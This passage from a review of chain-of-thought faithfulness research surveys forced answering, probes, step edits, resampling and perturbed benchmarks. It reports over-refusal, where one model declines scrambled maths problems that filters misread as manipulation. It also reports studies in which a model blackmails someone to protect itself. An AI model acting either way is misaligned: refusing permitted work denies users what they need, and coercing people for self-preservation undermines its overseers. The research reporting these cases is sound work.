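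Han and colleagues found the opposite on MMLU, using another model, Qwen3-8B, and the same type of probe as Boppana and colleagues. In one middle layer, the probe for the final answer exceeded its baseline by 63 points, while the probe for the next option mentioned exceeded its own by 23. The final-answer probe performed well above baseline even before the chain had referred to any option by letter. When the model was going to answer incorrectly, this probe mostly predicted the model's wrong choice rather than the correct one.

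This supports the finding that models often have an early answer to MMLU questions, but gives good reason not to assume the same about multi-step puzzles. The model, the task and the type of probe all changed between the two experiments, so Han and colleagues can't say which change reversed the result. They tried to vary the model and the task separately, but this failed because some of the probes didn't train properly.

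### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the single sentence that does most to settle the answer. They used forced answering after every sentence to track the probability of the model's final answer. If pᵢ is that probability after sentence i, the sentence's contribution is

Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest Δᵢ. For simplicity, the calculation uses only the probability of the answer's first token. This can go wrong when a different answer starts with the same token, as 49 and 420 may both start with 4, so chains where this happens are discarded.

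On MATH-500, the largest increase in a chain from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was typically 4.6 times the second largest. This difference is better evidence that the answer is settled suddenly than finding a boundary is, because every chain has a largest increase.

The boundary's position varied a lot between models. Google's Gemma 4 26B typically reached it after 13–23% of the chain, depending on the benchmark, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Scalena and colleagues call the steps after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning they accompany the answer without affecting it. Words such as "wait" and "but" opened about as many sentences after the boundary as before it, so it is hard to tell from the text that the answer has stopped changing.

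A further test changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains for the 2025 AIME by adding or subtracting up to 5. One condition kept only the part of the chain before the boundary and changed numbers there. The other kept the whole chain and changed only numbers after the boundary. With 20% of the numbers changed, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when the changes came before the boundary and in 95% when they came after. With 50% changed, the figures were 27% and 72%.

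The difference is large, but the comparison isn't quite fair. When the changes came after the boundary, the model could still rely on the intact earlier part. For changes before the boundary, the researchers had removed the rest of the chain, so no later text could have corrected the errors. The model also still reads the part after the boundary, since 28% of answers change when half the numbers there are wrong. Scalena and colleagues warn against treating the later steps as useless, because forced answering measures only their effect on the final answer.

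Before the boundary, models seem to still be working out the answer. They often gave a different answer with some confidence and later dropped it. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's chains with such an intermediate guess were 688 tokens long, compared with 306 for those without one. Separate attempts at the same problem also tended to go through the same wrong guesses, which suggests that the guesses come from the problem and aren't just noise from interrupting the model.

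### Difficulty or model family

Boppana and colleagues found that performative reasoning depends on task difficulty. They also compared R1 models of different sizes on MMLU and found that the final answer was readable earlier in the chain of thought in larger models, for which the same questions are easier. Scalena and colleagues say that model family matters more than difficulty.

Part of the disagreement comes from which problems each study included. Scalena and colleagues dropped cases where the model could already solve the problem without a chain of thought, and cases where the full chain raised the probability of the answer by less than 0.5. Boppana and colleagues kept such cases, which are the clearest examples of performative reasoning. Easy tasks contain more of these cases, so dropping them also removes much of the effect of difficulty.

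The results of Datta and colleagues, who kept all problems, help separate the two claims. The table shows how often the forced answer never changed, even briefly, and what share of reasoning tokens came after the last change, however brief.

| Model | Never changed, multiple choice | Never changed, maths | Tokens after last change, multiple choice | Tokens after last change, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
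| Qwen3-4B | 59% | 19% | 36% | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 21% | 36% | 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 55% | 18% | 35% | 51% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 68% | 31% | 40% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 56% | 10% | 47% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 50% | 8% | 36% | 25% |

Whether the model has its answer from the start depends mainly on the task. Every model kept its first answer far more often on multiple-choice questions than on maths problems, though part of this gap is due to the format, since a random guess among four options matches the final answer a quarter of the time. How long a model continues after its answer last changes depends more on the model. On maths, the share of the chain of thought that comes after the last change ranges from 25% to 51% across models. This share also depends on reasoning effort, which users can set. For GPT-OSS-20B, it rises from 25% at medium effort to 40% at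 high effort.

An early boundary may therefore reflect how much a model writes after settling on an answer, rather than how little reasoning it needs. If two models both settle on an answer after 300 tokens, and one stops at 600 while the other keeps checking until 2,000, their boundaries are at 50% and 15%. Some of the difference between gpt-oss and Gemma could come from how much they write afterwards. So both groups may be right about what they measured. Difficulty has more influence on whether a model needs its chain, while the choice of model has more influence on how much text follows once the answer is settled.

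### What an early answer can be

Forced answers that stay the same throughout the chain of thought show that the model had its answer early, but not how it reached that answer. It may have recalled the answer, computed it internally, or guessed it and used the rest of the chain to check the guess.

R1 probably answers many MMLU questions from recall. Remembering what "New World Order" meant requires no derivation, so R1's long deliberation is performative, but its answer isn't a shortcut. Recalling the answer to a competition problem would be a shortcut. Forcing the model to answer at different points in its chain of thought can produce the same answer throughout in both cases, so researchers also need to change the problem to tell them apart.

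Internal computation is more likely for some of Yu and colleagues' puzzles. ReasoningGym generates new instances, so a model that solves them without a chain of thought usually can't have memorized the answers. Yu and colleagues suggest that their models learned shortcuts on the matrix puzzles, but low CIR and SR don't establish this, because a model can use a sound method even if its chain of thought is useless.

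Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) report what looks like stronger evidence of internal computation in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. They copied the activations of one token in a chain of thought into a run where the same model had to answer directly. Llama 3.1 8B got only 8.7% of school arithmetic problems right when answering directly. But for 99.5% of the problems, copying the activations of at least one token produced the correct answer, including for most of the problems where the original chain had ended in a wrong answer.

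That figure is less impressive than it sounds because the team tried every token in about half the layers, or about 2,400 attempts per problem for a chain of 150 tokens. When they replaced the successful activations with random numbers of the same overall size, 21% still led to a correct answer. The copied activations also often prompted the model to write out its own reasoning, especially those from verbs and names. Activations from early in the chain worked best. Mehrafarin and colleagues take this as evidence that the activations contain information useful for solving the problem. The results don't show that the answer was already there, because the model may have worked it out after the intervention.

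The remaining possibility, a guess followed by a check, is the easiest to miss with forced answering. Suppose a model's first guess is right on 80 problems out of 100, and it then checks every guess and corrects 15 of the 20 wrong ones. The checks raise accuracy from 80% to 95%, but the forced answer never changes on the other 85 problems, so the checks there look like wasted text. There was no way to tell in advance which guesses needed checking.

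This happened in one of R1's chains, on a question about what a line of code prints in Python 3. Early on, the probe's top prediction was the option that would be correct in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 went through the choices. At step 38, the chain mentioned the difference between the two versions, and both the chain and the probe switched to another answer. Stopping at 90% confidence would have given the wrong answer.

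Researchers can roughly estimate how much such checks contribute by stopping a model early and measuring how much accuracy it loses. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95%, which kept 97% of its performance on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens. Most of the later text was therefore unnecessary on these questions. Scalena and colleagues trained a different probe to recognise when gpt-oss-20b had reached its final answer. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles that require many deductions, stopping when that probe detected a final answer lowered accuracy from 97% to 86% and saved only 6% of the tokens. Some of this loss occurred because the probe, which was trained on maths problems, stopped the model too early, but the loss also shows that a model may still correct an answer that looks final.

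## What happens when steps are altered or removed

To find out which steps a model's answer depended on, researchers alter or remove a step and check whether the answer changes. Forced answering can't identify these steps, though it can show when the answer stops changing.

### Adding a mistake

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) established the basic design for these experiments. A language model with 175 billion parameters wrote chains of thought, about four sentences long on average, for multiple-choice questions. A second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake. The researchers deleted everything after that sentence and had the first model continue the chain and choose an answer.

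In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own at least one TV, 24% of those own at least four, and the task is to find the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four. The first model originally multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and chose 7.2%. When the second model changed the 24% to 20% in the chain, the first model took 20% of 30% and got 6%, even though the question still contained the correct figure. Because 6% wasn't one of the options, it chose 4.67%.

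When a mistake was added to the model's chain of thought, the model's answer changed about 52% of the time on algebra word problems but only 7% of the time on easy science questions, averaged over the positions of the mistake. The model scored 96% on the science questions with or without a chain. Some answers would probably have changed even without the mistake, because the model resampled the rest of the chain. On most tasks, larger models' answers depended less on the chain.

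A chain can also influence the answer without improving it. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation for a text, writing a chain lowered accuracy by about 5 points, yet mistakes in the chain changed the answer about as often as on MMLU, where the chain helped.

### Ignoring, correcting or following the error

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu distinguish three ways a model can respond to a mistake inserted into its chain of thought. Suppose a woman has 5 apples and buys 3 more, and the chain includes the step "Total = 5 + 3 = 8." The researchers change the step so that she buys 7 and the total is 5 + 7 = 12, then delete the rest of the chain. If the model continues with "So she has 8 apples total", it has ignored the error, perhaps because it read the 3 in the question or already had the answer. If it points out that the number in the problem is 3 and recalculates,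 it has corrected the error. If it writes "She now has 12 apples", it has followed the error, and the altered step has determined the answer.

Their main model was Google's Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary chat model that writes a chain when asked. They used questions from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps. In each chain, they altered one step, either a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. In GSM8K they changed a number or an operation, and in the other two datasets they inserted a false statement, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. This produced 21,238 continuations, which they sorted with the help of another language model.

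| Dataset | Accuracy before changes | Ignored | Corrected | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The model followed the error more often on datasets that were harder for it. The division between ignoring and correcting the error is much less reliable: among continuations that kept the correct answer, the share classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the judging model's instructions. The 40.9% is probably too high as well, because the scoring sometimes marked correct answers as wrong when they were words or letters. Human annotators found that the model had followed the error in 24% of a random sample of BIG-Bench Hard continuations, compared with 44% under the original labels. They found 15% for MMLU and none for GSM8K, so the order of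 the datasets stays the same.

The datasets also differed in the kind of change, so Jia and Mu tried both kinds on an easy and a hard arithmetic task. These are the shares of continuations that followed the error:

| Kind of change | GSM8K | Multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Altered number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

In a statistical model covering all the tasks, task difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of change for 0.8%. The second figure understates how much the kind of change matters, since on the hard arithmetic, altering a number misled the language model more than three times as often as a false statement did. "Difficulty" is also a ranking of four groups of tasks, so its share includes the effects of anything else that differs between them.

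Jia and Mu consider the variation across MMLU subjects their cleanest evidence, because the question format and the kinds of false statement stay the same. The model followed the error in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts. But questions about global facts mostly require recall, and a model that is unsure of a fact may accept a confident claim that the answer is B. That claim adds something that wasn't in the original step, so following it doesn't show that the model needed the step, let alone that it was computing the answer step by step.

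A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 followed errors much less often, with rates of 5.1% on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu attribute this to a habit of checking that comes from reinforcement learning. However, they altered the solution that this model writes after its chain of thought, not the chain itself. The model has usually worked out an answer by that point, so the low rates are weak evidence about whether it used its chain.

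### Repairing the damage

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, altered the chains themselves. They took nine open reasoning models and problems in maths, science and logic that all nine had solved. At five points in each chain, they inserted material such as a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia, then sampled eight continuations. For nearly all problems, most of the continuations still reached the correct answer. Early changes did more harm, and larger models generally recovered better.

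Recovery often took a lot of extra work. Irrelevant text and errors could lengthen the chain by more than 200%, and the models often wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" before recovering. A model that recalculates a spoiled result may well have relied on the original. In the apple example, a model that notices the wrong 7 and recalculates 8 could still have used the 8 in its undisturbed chain. The unchanged answer shows only that the model could replace the step, not that the step was decorative. The choice of problems also made recovery easier, since even the weakest of the nine models had solved them all.

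Reasoning models became less accurate when von Recum and colleagues had another model reword the whole chain of thought without changing its meaning. The rewording removed many expressions of doubt, and the models then wrote shorter continuations. Lanham and colleagues had found that rewording made little difference, but their model wrote only a few sentences and had no training in long reasoning. Words such as "wait" may matter in reasoning models because they lead to a check, even though they contain no part of the solution.

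### The true-thinking score

One way to prevent repairs is to make the model answer immediately after the altered step. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) do this in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* to compute a true-thinking score, which they adapt from the average treatment effect in statistics. The score measures how much the original step, compared with a version with slightly different numbers, changes the chance that the model gives the answer it reaches after its full chain.

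The score also tries to deal with redundancy. If a chain works out 8 in one step and confirms it in the next, spoiling either step may have no effect, because the other still contains the 8. The team therefore measures the effect of each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in all of them altered. Let P(c, x) be the probability of the model's final answer, where c is 1 if the earlier steps are intact and 0 if they are altered, and x is 1 or 0 in the same way for the step under test. Then

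- necessity: N = P(1, 1) − P(1, 0)
- sufficiency: S = P(0, 1) − P(0, 0)
- true-thinking score: TTS = ½ (|N| + |S|)

For example, a step might check an earlier result. If the earlier steps are intact, the probability of the answer might be 0.95 with the original check and 0.93 with an altered one, so N is 0.02. If the earlier steps are altered, the original check might raise the probability from 0.10 to 0.70, so S is 0.60. The score is then 0.31. A test that left the earlier steps intact would have classed this check as decorative, although it can make the answer much more likely when the earlier steps are wrong.

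Zhao and colleagues treat steps that score 0.005 or less as decorative. On competition problems from the MATH dataset, nearly 60% of steps were decorative for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. The decorative steps included calculations and apparent self-checks. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, steps on AIME problems scored about 0.03 on average, with 6.4% scoring above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7.

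Results from deleting steps support the ranking. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH when the team removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. The team also fine-tuned a smaller Nemotron model on 300 chains from which they had removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps. The smaller model's average chain on MATH shrank from 732 to 488 tokens, while its accuracy stayed at 88%.

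The score is less convincing as a count of useless steps. It depends on what the model would answer immediately after a step, so a step that sets up a calculation ten sentences later can score close to zero. This may be one reason later steps tend to score higher.

### Resampling a sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measure a sentence's importance by letting the model finish its reasoning with and without that sentence. They sample 100 continuations from just before the sentence and 100 from just after it. From the first set, they keep only the continuations that begin with a sentence whose meaning clearly differs from the original's. The sentence's importance is how much the final answers differ between the two sets.

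They applied this to a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, using ten problems that the model solved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model reasoned that each of the five digits becomes four binary digits, which gives 20. But the first 6 becomes only three digits, 110, because leading zeros are dropped, so the correct answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. It later got 419,430 and used that to reach the correct answer.

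Resampling shows a sharp rise in accuracy at sentence 13, because once the model has chosen this route it usually reaches the correct answer, 19. The rise doesn't appear with forced answering, because the model has to answer before it has done the conversion. The calculations that follow change the forced answer but have little importance under resampling, because the model would almost certainly have done them anyway.

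Across the 20 chains in the study, calculations ranked as the most important kind of sentence under forced answering, while plans and expressions of uncertainty, including changes of direction, ranked higher under resampling. Forced answering is better for finding where the model obtains a result, and resampling is better for finding where it chooses an approach. The commitment boundary and CIR both rely on forced answering, so they can miss early choices of approach.

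Resampling a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model often writes it again a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample until the idea stays out of the chain. They call the number of attempts the idea's resilience, and measure the sentence's effect only in chains where the idea never returns. They tested this in scenarios where a model can protect itself by threatening to expose someone's affair. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after roughly one to four attempts, and removing them hardly affected whether the model chose blackmail. Plans were harder to remove and affected that choice more.

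The same study gives the best evidence that edits can mislead because they look unnatural. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt. These had almost no effect on the decision when they were written by hand, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in another context. Sentences with the intended meaning that the model itself produced at that point in the chain had a much larger effect, and some kinds stopped the blackmail completely. An experiment that used only pasted-in text would have greatly underestimated their effect. But these were decisions about how to act, and a wrong number in a calculation may not seem out of place in the same way.

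Effects can also build up too gradually for a test of single steps to detect. Macar and colleagues gave a model MMLU questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and selected chains that reached the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the beginnings of these chains into prompts that had no hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The chains as a whole therefore affected the answer, even though they omitted the hint that had led to it.

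In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) test a step's effect without editing the text. They briefly train a copy of the model to make the step less likely, then score the step by comparing the original's and the copy's confidence in the same answer, given the same earlier steps. Neither model writes a continuation in which it could repair the reasoning. Removing high-scoring steps changed later answers more often than removing low-scoring ones, while accuracy on unrelated problems was about the same. The method assumes that making the words less likely also suppresses the computation behind them, which is hard to verify.

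### A few steps can be enough

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) studied how much of a chain a model needs, using maths problems that five reasoning models could solve with a chain but rarely without one. They cut each chain at the earliest point from which the model could answer, removed steps that gave the answer away, and then deleted further steps one at a time. They kept a deletion only if at least four out of five sampled answers were still correct and the model still assigned the remaining text a fairly high probability.

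When signals from inside the model determined the order of deletion, an average of 18% to 31% of the steps remained, depending on the model and dataset. The models needed some of the chain, but not most of it. Deleting steps in random order worked nearly as well, leaving 22% to 33%. A random order would probably do much worse if only one small set of steps could support the answer. More likely, many chains contain several overlapping sets that are each enough, so the model may have used a step even if it can be deleted.

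Chains of thought for harder problems also seem to contain fewer redundant steps. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, replaced steps with alternatives and dropped those that proved unnecessary. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, this cut GSM8K chains from an average of 8.1 steps to 2.0 and raised accuracy from 90% to 97%. Chains for the harder AIME problems only went from 12.5 steps to 12.3. Part of the difference may come from the method, which shortens only chains that reach the correct answer. The model had solved just 17% of the AIME problems.

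### Steps that look important

Readers are poor at telling which steps matter. In the deletion experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro read the chains and ranked the steps by importance. Deleting steps according to its ranking left 31% to 43% of them, which is worse than deleting at random. When it classified individual steps as important or removable, it was right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes on the reasoning models' activations were right at least 80% of the time, but they had an advantage because the labels also came from signals inside the models.

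*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a geometry problem. The model writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks look equally important, but the first had no effect on the chance of reaching the model's final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94% by uncovering a wrong sign.

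They measured this by sampling 50 continuations from each step, and called a step consequential if it very probably changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. For Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off, only about 2% of steps were consequential. Four models tried to find these steps by reading the text, and the best reached about a ninth of the score achievable given the noise in the measurements. Training models for the task helped a lot on chains that ended in wrong answers, perhaps because the decisive step there was often the one that stated the answer. On chains with correct answers, even the trained models reached only 10% to 20% of the achievable score.

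The 2% counts only steps that change the chance of success, so it can leave out steps that do useful work. Du and colleagues point out that a strong model evaluating a logical expression may reach the correct answer from every point in its chain. None of its steps would then count as consequential, even if the model needs the intermediate results.

With thinking mode on, the share of responses that were likely to succeed from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins, but a high chance of success at the start may only mean that the model reliably works out the answer later. Showing that it already has the answer would require stopping it at the start and making it answer immediately.

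### Training on irrelevant chains

All these experiments alter chains after training. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues in Kambhampati's group (2025) instead altered the training data, giving some maze-solving models search records from unrelated mazes. In mazes without loops, models found a correct path 10% of the time when trained on paths alone, 80% with correct records and 83% with unrelated ones. In cave-like mazes with loops, the model trained on unrelated records succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 56% for the one trained on correct records.

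Replacing a small share of the correct records with irrelevant ones lowered accuracy, but replacing more of them eventually raised it again, until it matched or exceeded the accuracy with only correct records. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the records' consistency matters more than their meaning. They found broadly similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which had already learned from ordinary text.

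An irrelevant record contains no information about the maze the model has to solve, so something else must explain the improvement over training on paths alone. The extra tokens may let the network do more computation, as filler tokens do for some models. The paths could also be easier to learn when the training text includes other material about mazes.

Reinforcement learning could make valid records rarer. Under GRPO, the model trained on correct records of cave-like mazes improved from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid record fell from 81% to 43%.

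A chain can therefore help even when it doesn't make sense, but this is weak evidence that models ignore chains that do make sense. On mazes like those in its training data, the model trained on correct records produced a valid record with about 98% of its correct paths, and it may have derived those paths from the records. The model trained on irrelevant records must have found its paths some other way, with almost the same accuracy. One could test whether the first model uses its records by altering a record partway through and checking whether the path changes.

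## What happens when the problem is changed

Researchers change a problem to find out whether a model's method would work on a different one. Altering the chain of thought can't show this, though it can show whether the answer depended on that chain. A question from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition, illustrates the four main kinds of change. Alicia and Beth live in cities 45 miles apart and leave at the same time, cycling towards each other. Alicia rides at 18 miles per hour and Beth at 12. How far from Alicia's city do they meet? The distance between them shrinks by 30 miles per hour, so they meet after an hour and a half, when Alicia has ridden 27 miles.

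| Kind of change | New version | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The cyclists are called Omar and Lin | 27 miles |
| New numbers | They ride at 20 and 10 miles per hour | 30 miles |
| An edit that breaks the usual method | Beth rides away from Alicia instead of towards her | 135 miles |
| Greater length | Each day they start only as far apart as Alicia rode the day before, and the question asks how far she rides on day three | 9.72 miles |

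Suppose Alicia and Beth start 45 miles apart and ride toward each other at 18 and 12 miles per hour, so Alicia rides 27 miles before they meet. A model that solves this problem but fails when it is reworded was probably relying on the wording. A model that passes may still have recognised the problem and recalled 27. Changing the numbers so that the answer is 30 rules that out, but the model could still get 30 from a memorised formula that multiplies the distance by Alicia's share of the combined speed. If Beth instead rides away from Alicia, with the original numbers, the formula still gives 27. The correct answer is 135, because Alicia now gains on Beth by only 6 miles per hour and needs seven and a half hours to catch up. A model that answers 27 has used a familiar method where it doesn't apply.

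The three-day version repeats the same calculation three times, giving 27, 16.2 and then 9.72. It tests whether a model can carry out a method reliably. A model that fails may have used the right method but made one mistake.

### Rewording

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), from researchers at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers. In its best-known result, adding one clause that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer cut accuracy by up to 65%.

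Newer models do much better on such changes. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, altered the same 100 problems by paraphrasing them, adding typing errors, changing the layout, or inserting irrelevant sentences or padding. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini solved 98% of the originals and scored at least 96% on each type of change, with larger changes weighted more heavily. GPT-4o mini, an ordinary chat model, fell from 89% to 68% with irrelevant sentences and to 65% with padding. But the altered problems kept their original numbers, and GSM8K has been public since 2021, so recalled answers could have helped the models pass.

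Small models can fail after much smaller edits. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) tested three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 677 pairs of GSM8K problems. The second problem in each pair had different character names or number formats, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". They counted a flip when a model got the original right and the altered version wrong.

| Model | All pairs | Names changed | Number format changed |
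|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These rates overstate the loss of accuracy, because they leave out problems that went from wrong to right. Suppose a model solves 70 problems out of 100, and changing the names randomly changes which 70 it solves. About 21 answers would flip from right to wrong, while accuracy stayed at 70%. Random changes like this can produce a flip rate of up to 25%, so they could explain most of the flips after name changes. The rates for number formats are too high to explain this way and must include a real loss of accuracy. None of the three models is a reasoning model, so we can learn little from these results about what RLVR does.

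In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 changes to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. Some changes replaced words with defined substitutes or inserted "not not" before adjectives. Others reversed the word order, interleaved the letters of two problems, or wrote the text in a zigzag on a grid. A program can undo every change, and the prompt included the decoding rule whenever one was needed.

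The strongest models lost little accuracy. Averaged over the 13 changes, accuracy dropped by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Open models lost up to 54%, and some scored zero on particular changes. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to manipulate the model. Counting refusals as wrong answers makes sense for a user who needs the problem solved, but it doesn't show how Claude solves problems.

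The open models' losses are also hard to interpret, because the models had to decode the text before they could start on the mathematics. Scattering the letters breaks words into unfamiliar tokens. All the models handled the word substitutions fairly well. The severe failures came mostly when the words or letters were out of order or laid out in a grid. Even Gemini's score on the 2024 problems dropped from 99% when the text zigzagged across the rows to 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Some models may also have reached their token limits before finishing. One 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of 32,000 tokens wrote an average of 27,000 on text arranged around a rectangle and got nothing right.

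Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open models' reasoning is overfitted to standard text. Asking the models only to restore the original wording would show how much of the loss comes from decoding. The benchmark also can't rule out recall in the strong models, because a model that has decoded the text has the published AIME problem word for word.

### New numbers

The question about Alicia and Beth comes from *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025), which uses templates written for problems from the 2023 AMC and the 2024 and 2025 AIME. In this template, Alicia's speed varies and Beth's is set so that the two speeds add up to 30. Each template produces up to five versions, and a short formula gives the correct answer to each.

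Yao and colleagues tested the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, five models of the same size trained with reinforcement learning, and several larger ones. They report a loose score, the average accuracy over all versions, and a strict score, which gives credit for a problem only if the model solves every version. These are some of the results for the AMC:

| Model | Original problems | Loose score | Strict score |
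|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base model) | 36.9% | 22.7% | 2.0% |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 65.6% | 54.4% | 36.8% |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 73.9% | 72.0% | 57.0% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3% | 85.7% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 100% | 99.2% | 96.4% |

On the strict score, the accuracy of the six models, including the base model, fell by an average of 47.9% on the AMC, 58.8% on the 2024 AIME and 72.9% on the 2025 AIME. On the loose score, it fell by only about 15%, 16% and 14%.

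The strict score would fall even if a model had no preference for the original numbers. A model with an 80% chance of solving any version of a problem would solve all five only 33% of the time. The drop from 80% on the original problems to 33% would look like a large loss, even though changing the numbers had no effect. The loose score is therefore the better test of recall.

The strict score better shows whether failures cluster on particular problems. On the 2025 AIME, OpenAI's o4-mini at its high-effort setting had a loose score of 87%. If its failures had fallen at random, it would have solved all five versions of only about half the problems, but its strict score was 77%. The model seems to have solved some problems with almost any numbers and often failed on others, as one would expect if it had a general method for some types of problem and not for others.

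The loose scores also show signs of leaked problems. The base model lost 38% of its accuracy on the AMC, and tests with partial prompts had already suggested that Qwen's training data included many AMC problems. Oat-Zero-7B fell from 34.0% to 22.3% on the 2024 AIME but only from 9.2% to 8.4% on the newer exam. Other models trained with reinforcement learning lost very little. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B lost less than 3 percentage points on each of the three exams, so most of its score can't depend on remembering the original answers.

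Yao and colleagues say that some reinforcement learning methods rely on "superficial heuristics". Their loose scores support a weaker claim, that a few models benefited from familiar problems and others hardly did. This claim also needs some caution, because competition setters choose numbers that work out neatly, and new numbers can make the arithmetic harder even for a model that has never seen the original problem. Success on the changed problems is easier to interpret, although a model may still have memorised the method.

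### Edits that break the method

*MATH-Perturb* (2025) made simple edits to competition problems, after which the original method still works, and hard edits, after which it doesn't. If a model solves the simple versions but fails on the hard ones, it may be repeating a familiar method without checking that it applies, or the hard versions may just be harder to solve. Suppose Beth still rides towards Alicia but leaves half an hour late. Alicia covers 9 miles alone, and the two then close the remaining 36 miles in 1.2 hours, so they meet 30.6 miles from Alicia's city. This version takes an extra step, so a model could fail on it without having memorised anything.

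When a problem is changed, a model's wrong answers are often more informative than its drop in accuracy, since accuracy is the same whichever wrong answer the model gives. A model that still gives the original answer, 27, has almost certainly ignored the change, while one that gives a different wrong answer, such as 31.2, has probably noticed the change and miscalculated.

In Golsefid's hardest test, the edits make a problem impossible, and the model should point this out. The three commercial models, including o4-mini, did so only 7% to 8% of the time. They usually carried out the arithmetic and returned a number. Phi-4-mini, by far the weakest of the four models on the unaltered problems, objected to 47% of the impossible ones.

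The models seem to be applying a familiar routine where it doesn't fit. However, the prompt told them to return a final number, and o4-mini returned only the answer, so it may have noticed the problem and followed the instruction anyway. The instruction can't be the whole explanation, because all four models objected to more than 90% of problems with missing information. But a model can't complete a calculation when a number is missing, whereas it still has every number it needs when the premise is impossible. The models may check whether they can complete a calculation more reliably than they check whether it makes sense.

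### Longer puzzles

The best-known test of what happens when solutions get longer is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the Apple study that Bubeck calls wrong. One of its four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length, but the rule for choosing the next move stays the same.

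Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. Reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with more disks their accuracy fell to zero. The models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they wrote less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt made almost no difference. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* took the study as evidence that even the latest reasoning models do not reason reliably beyond what they were trained on.

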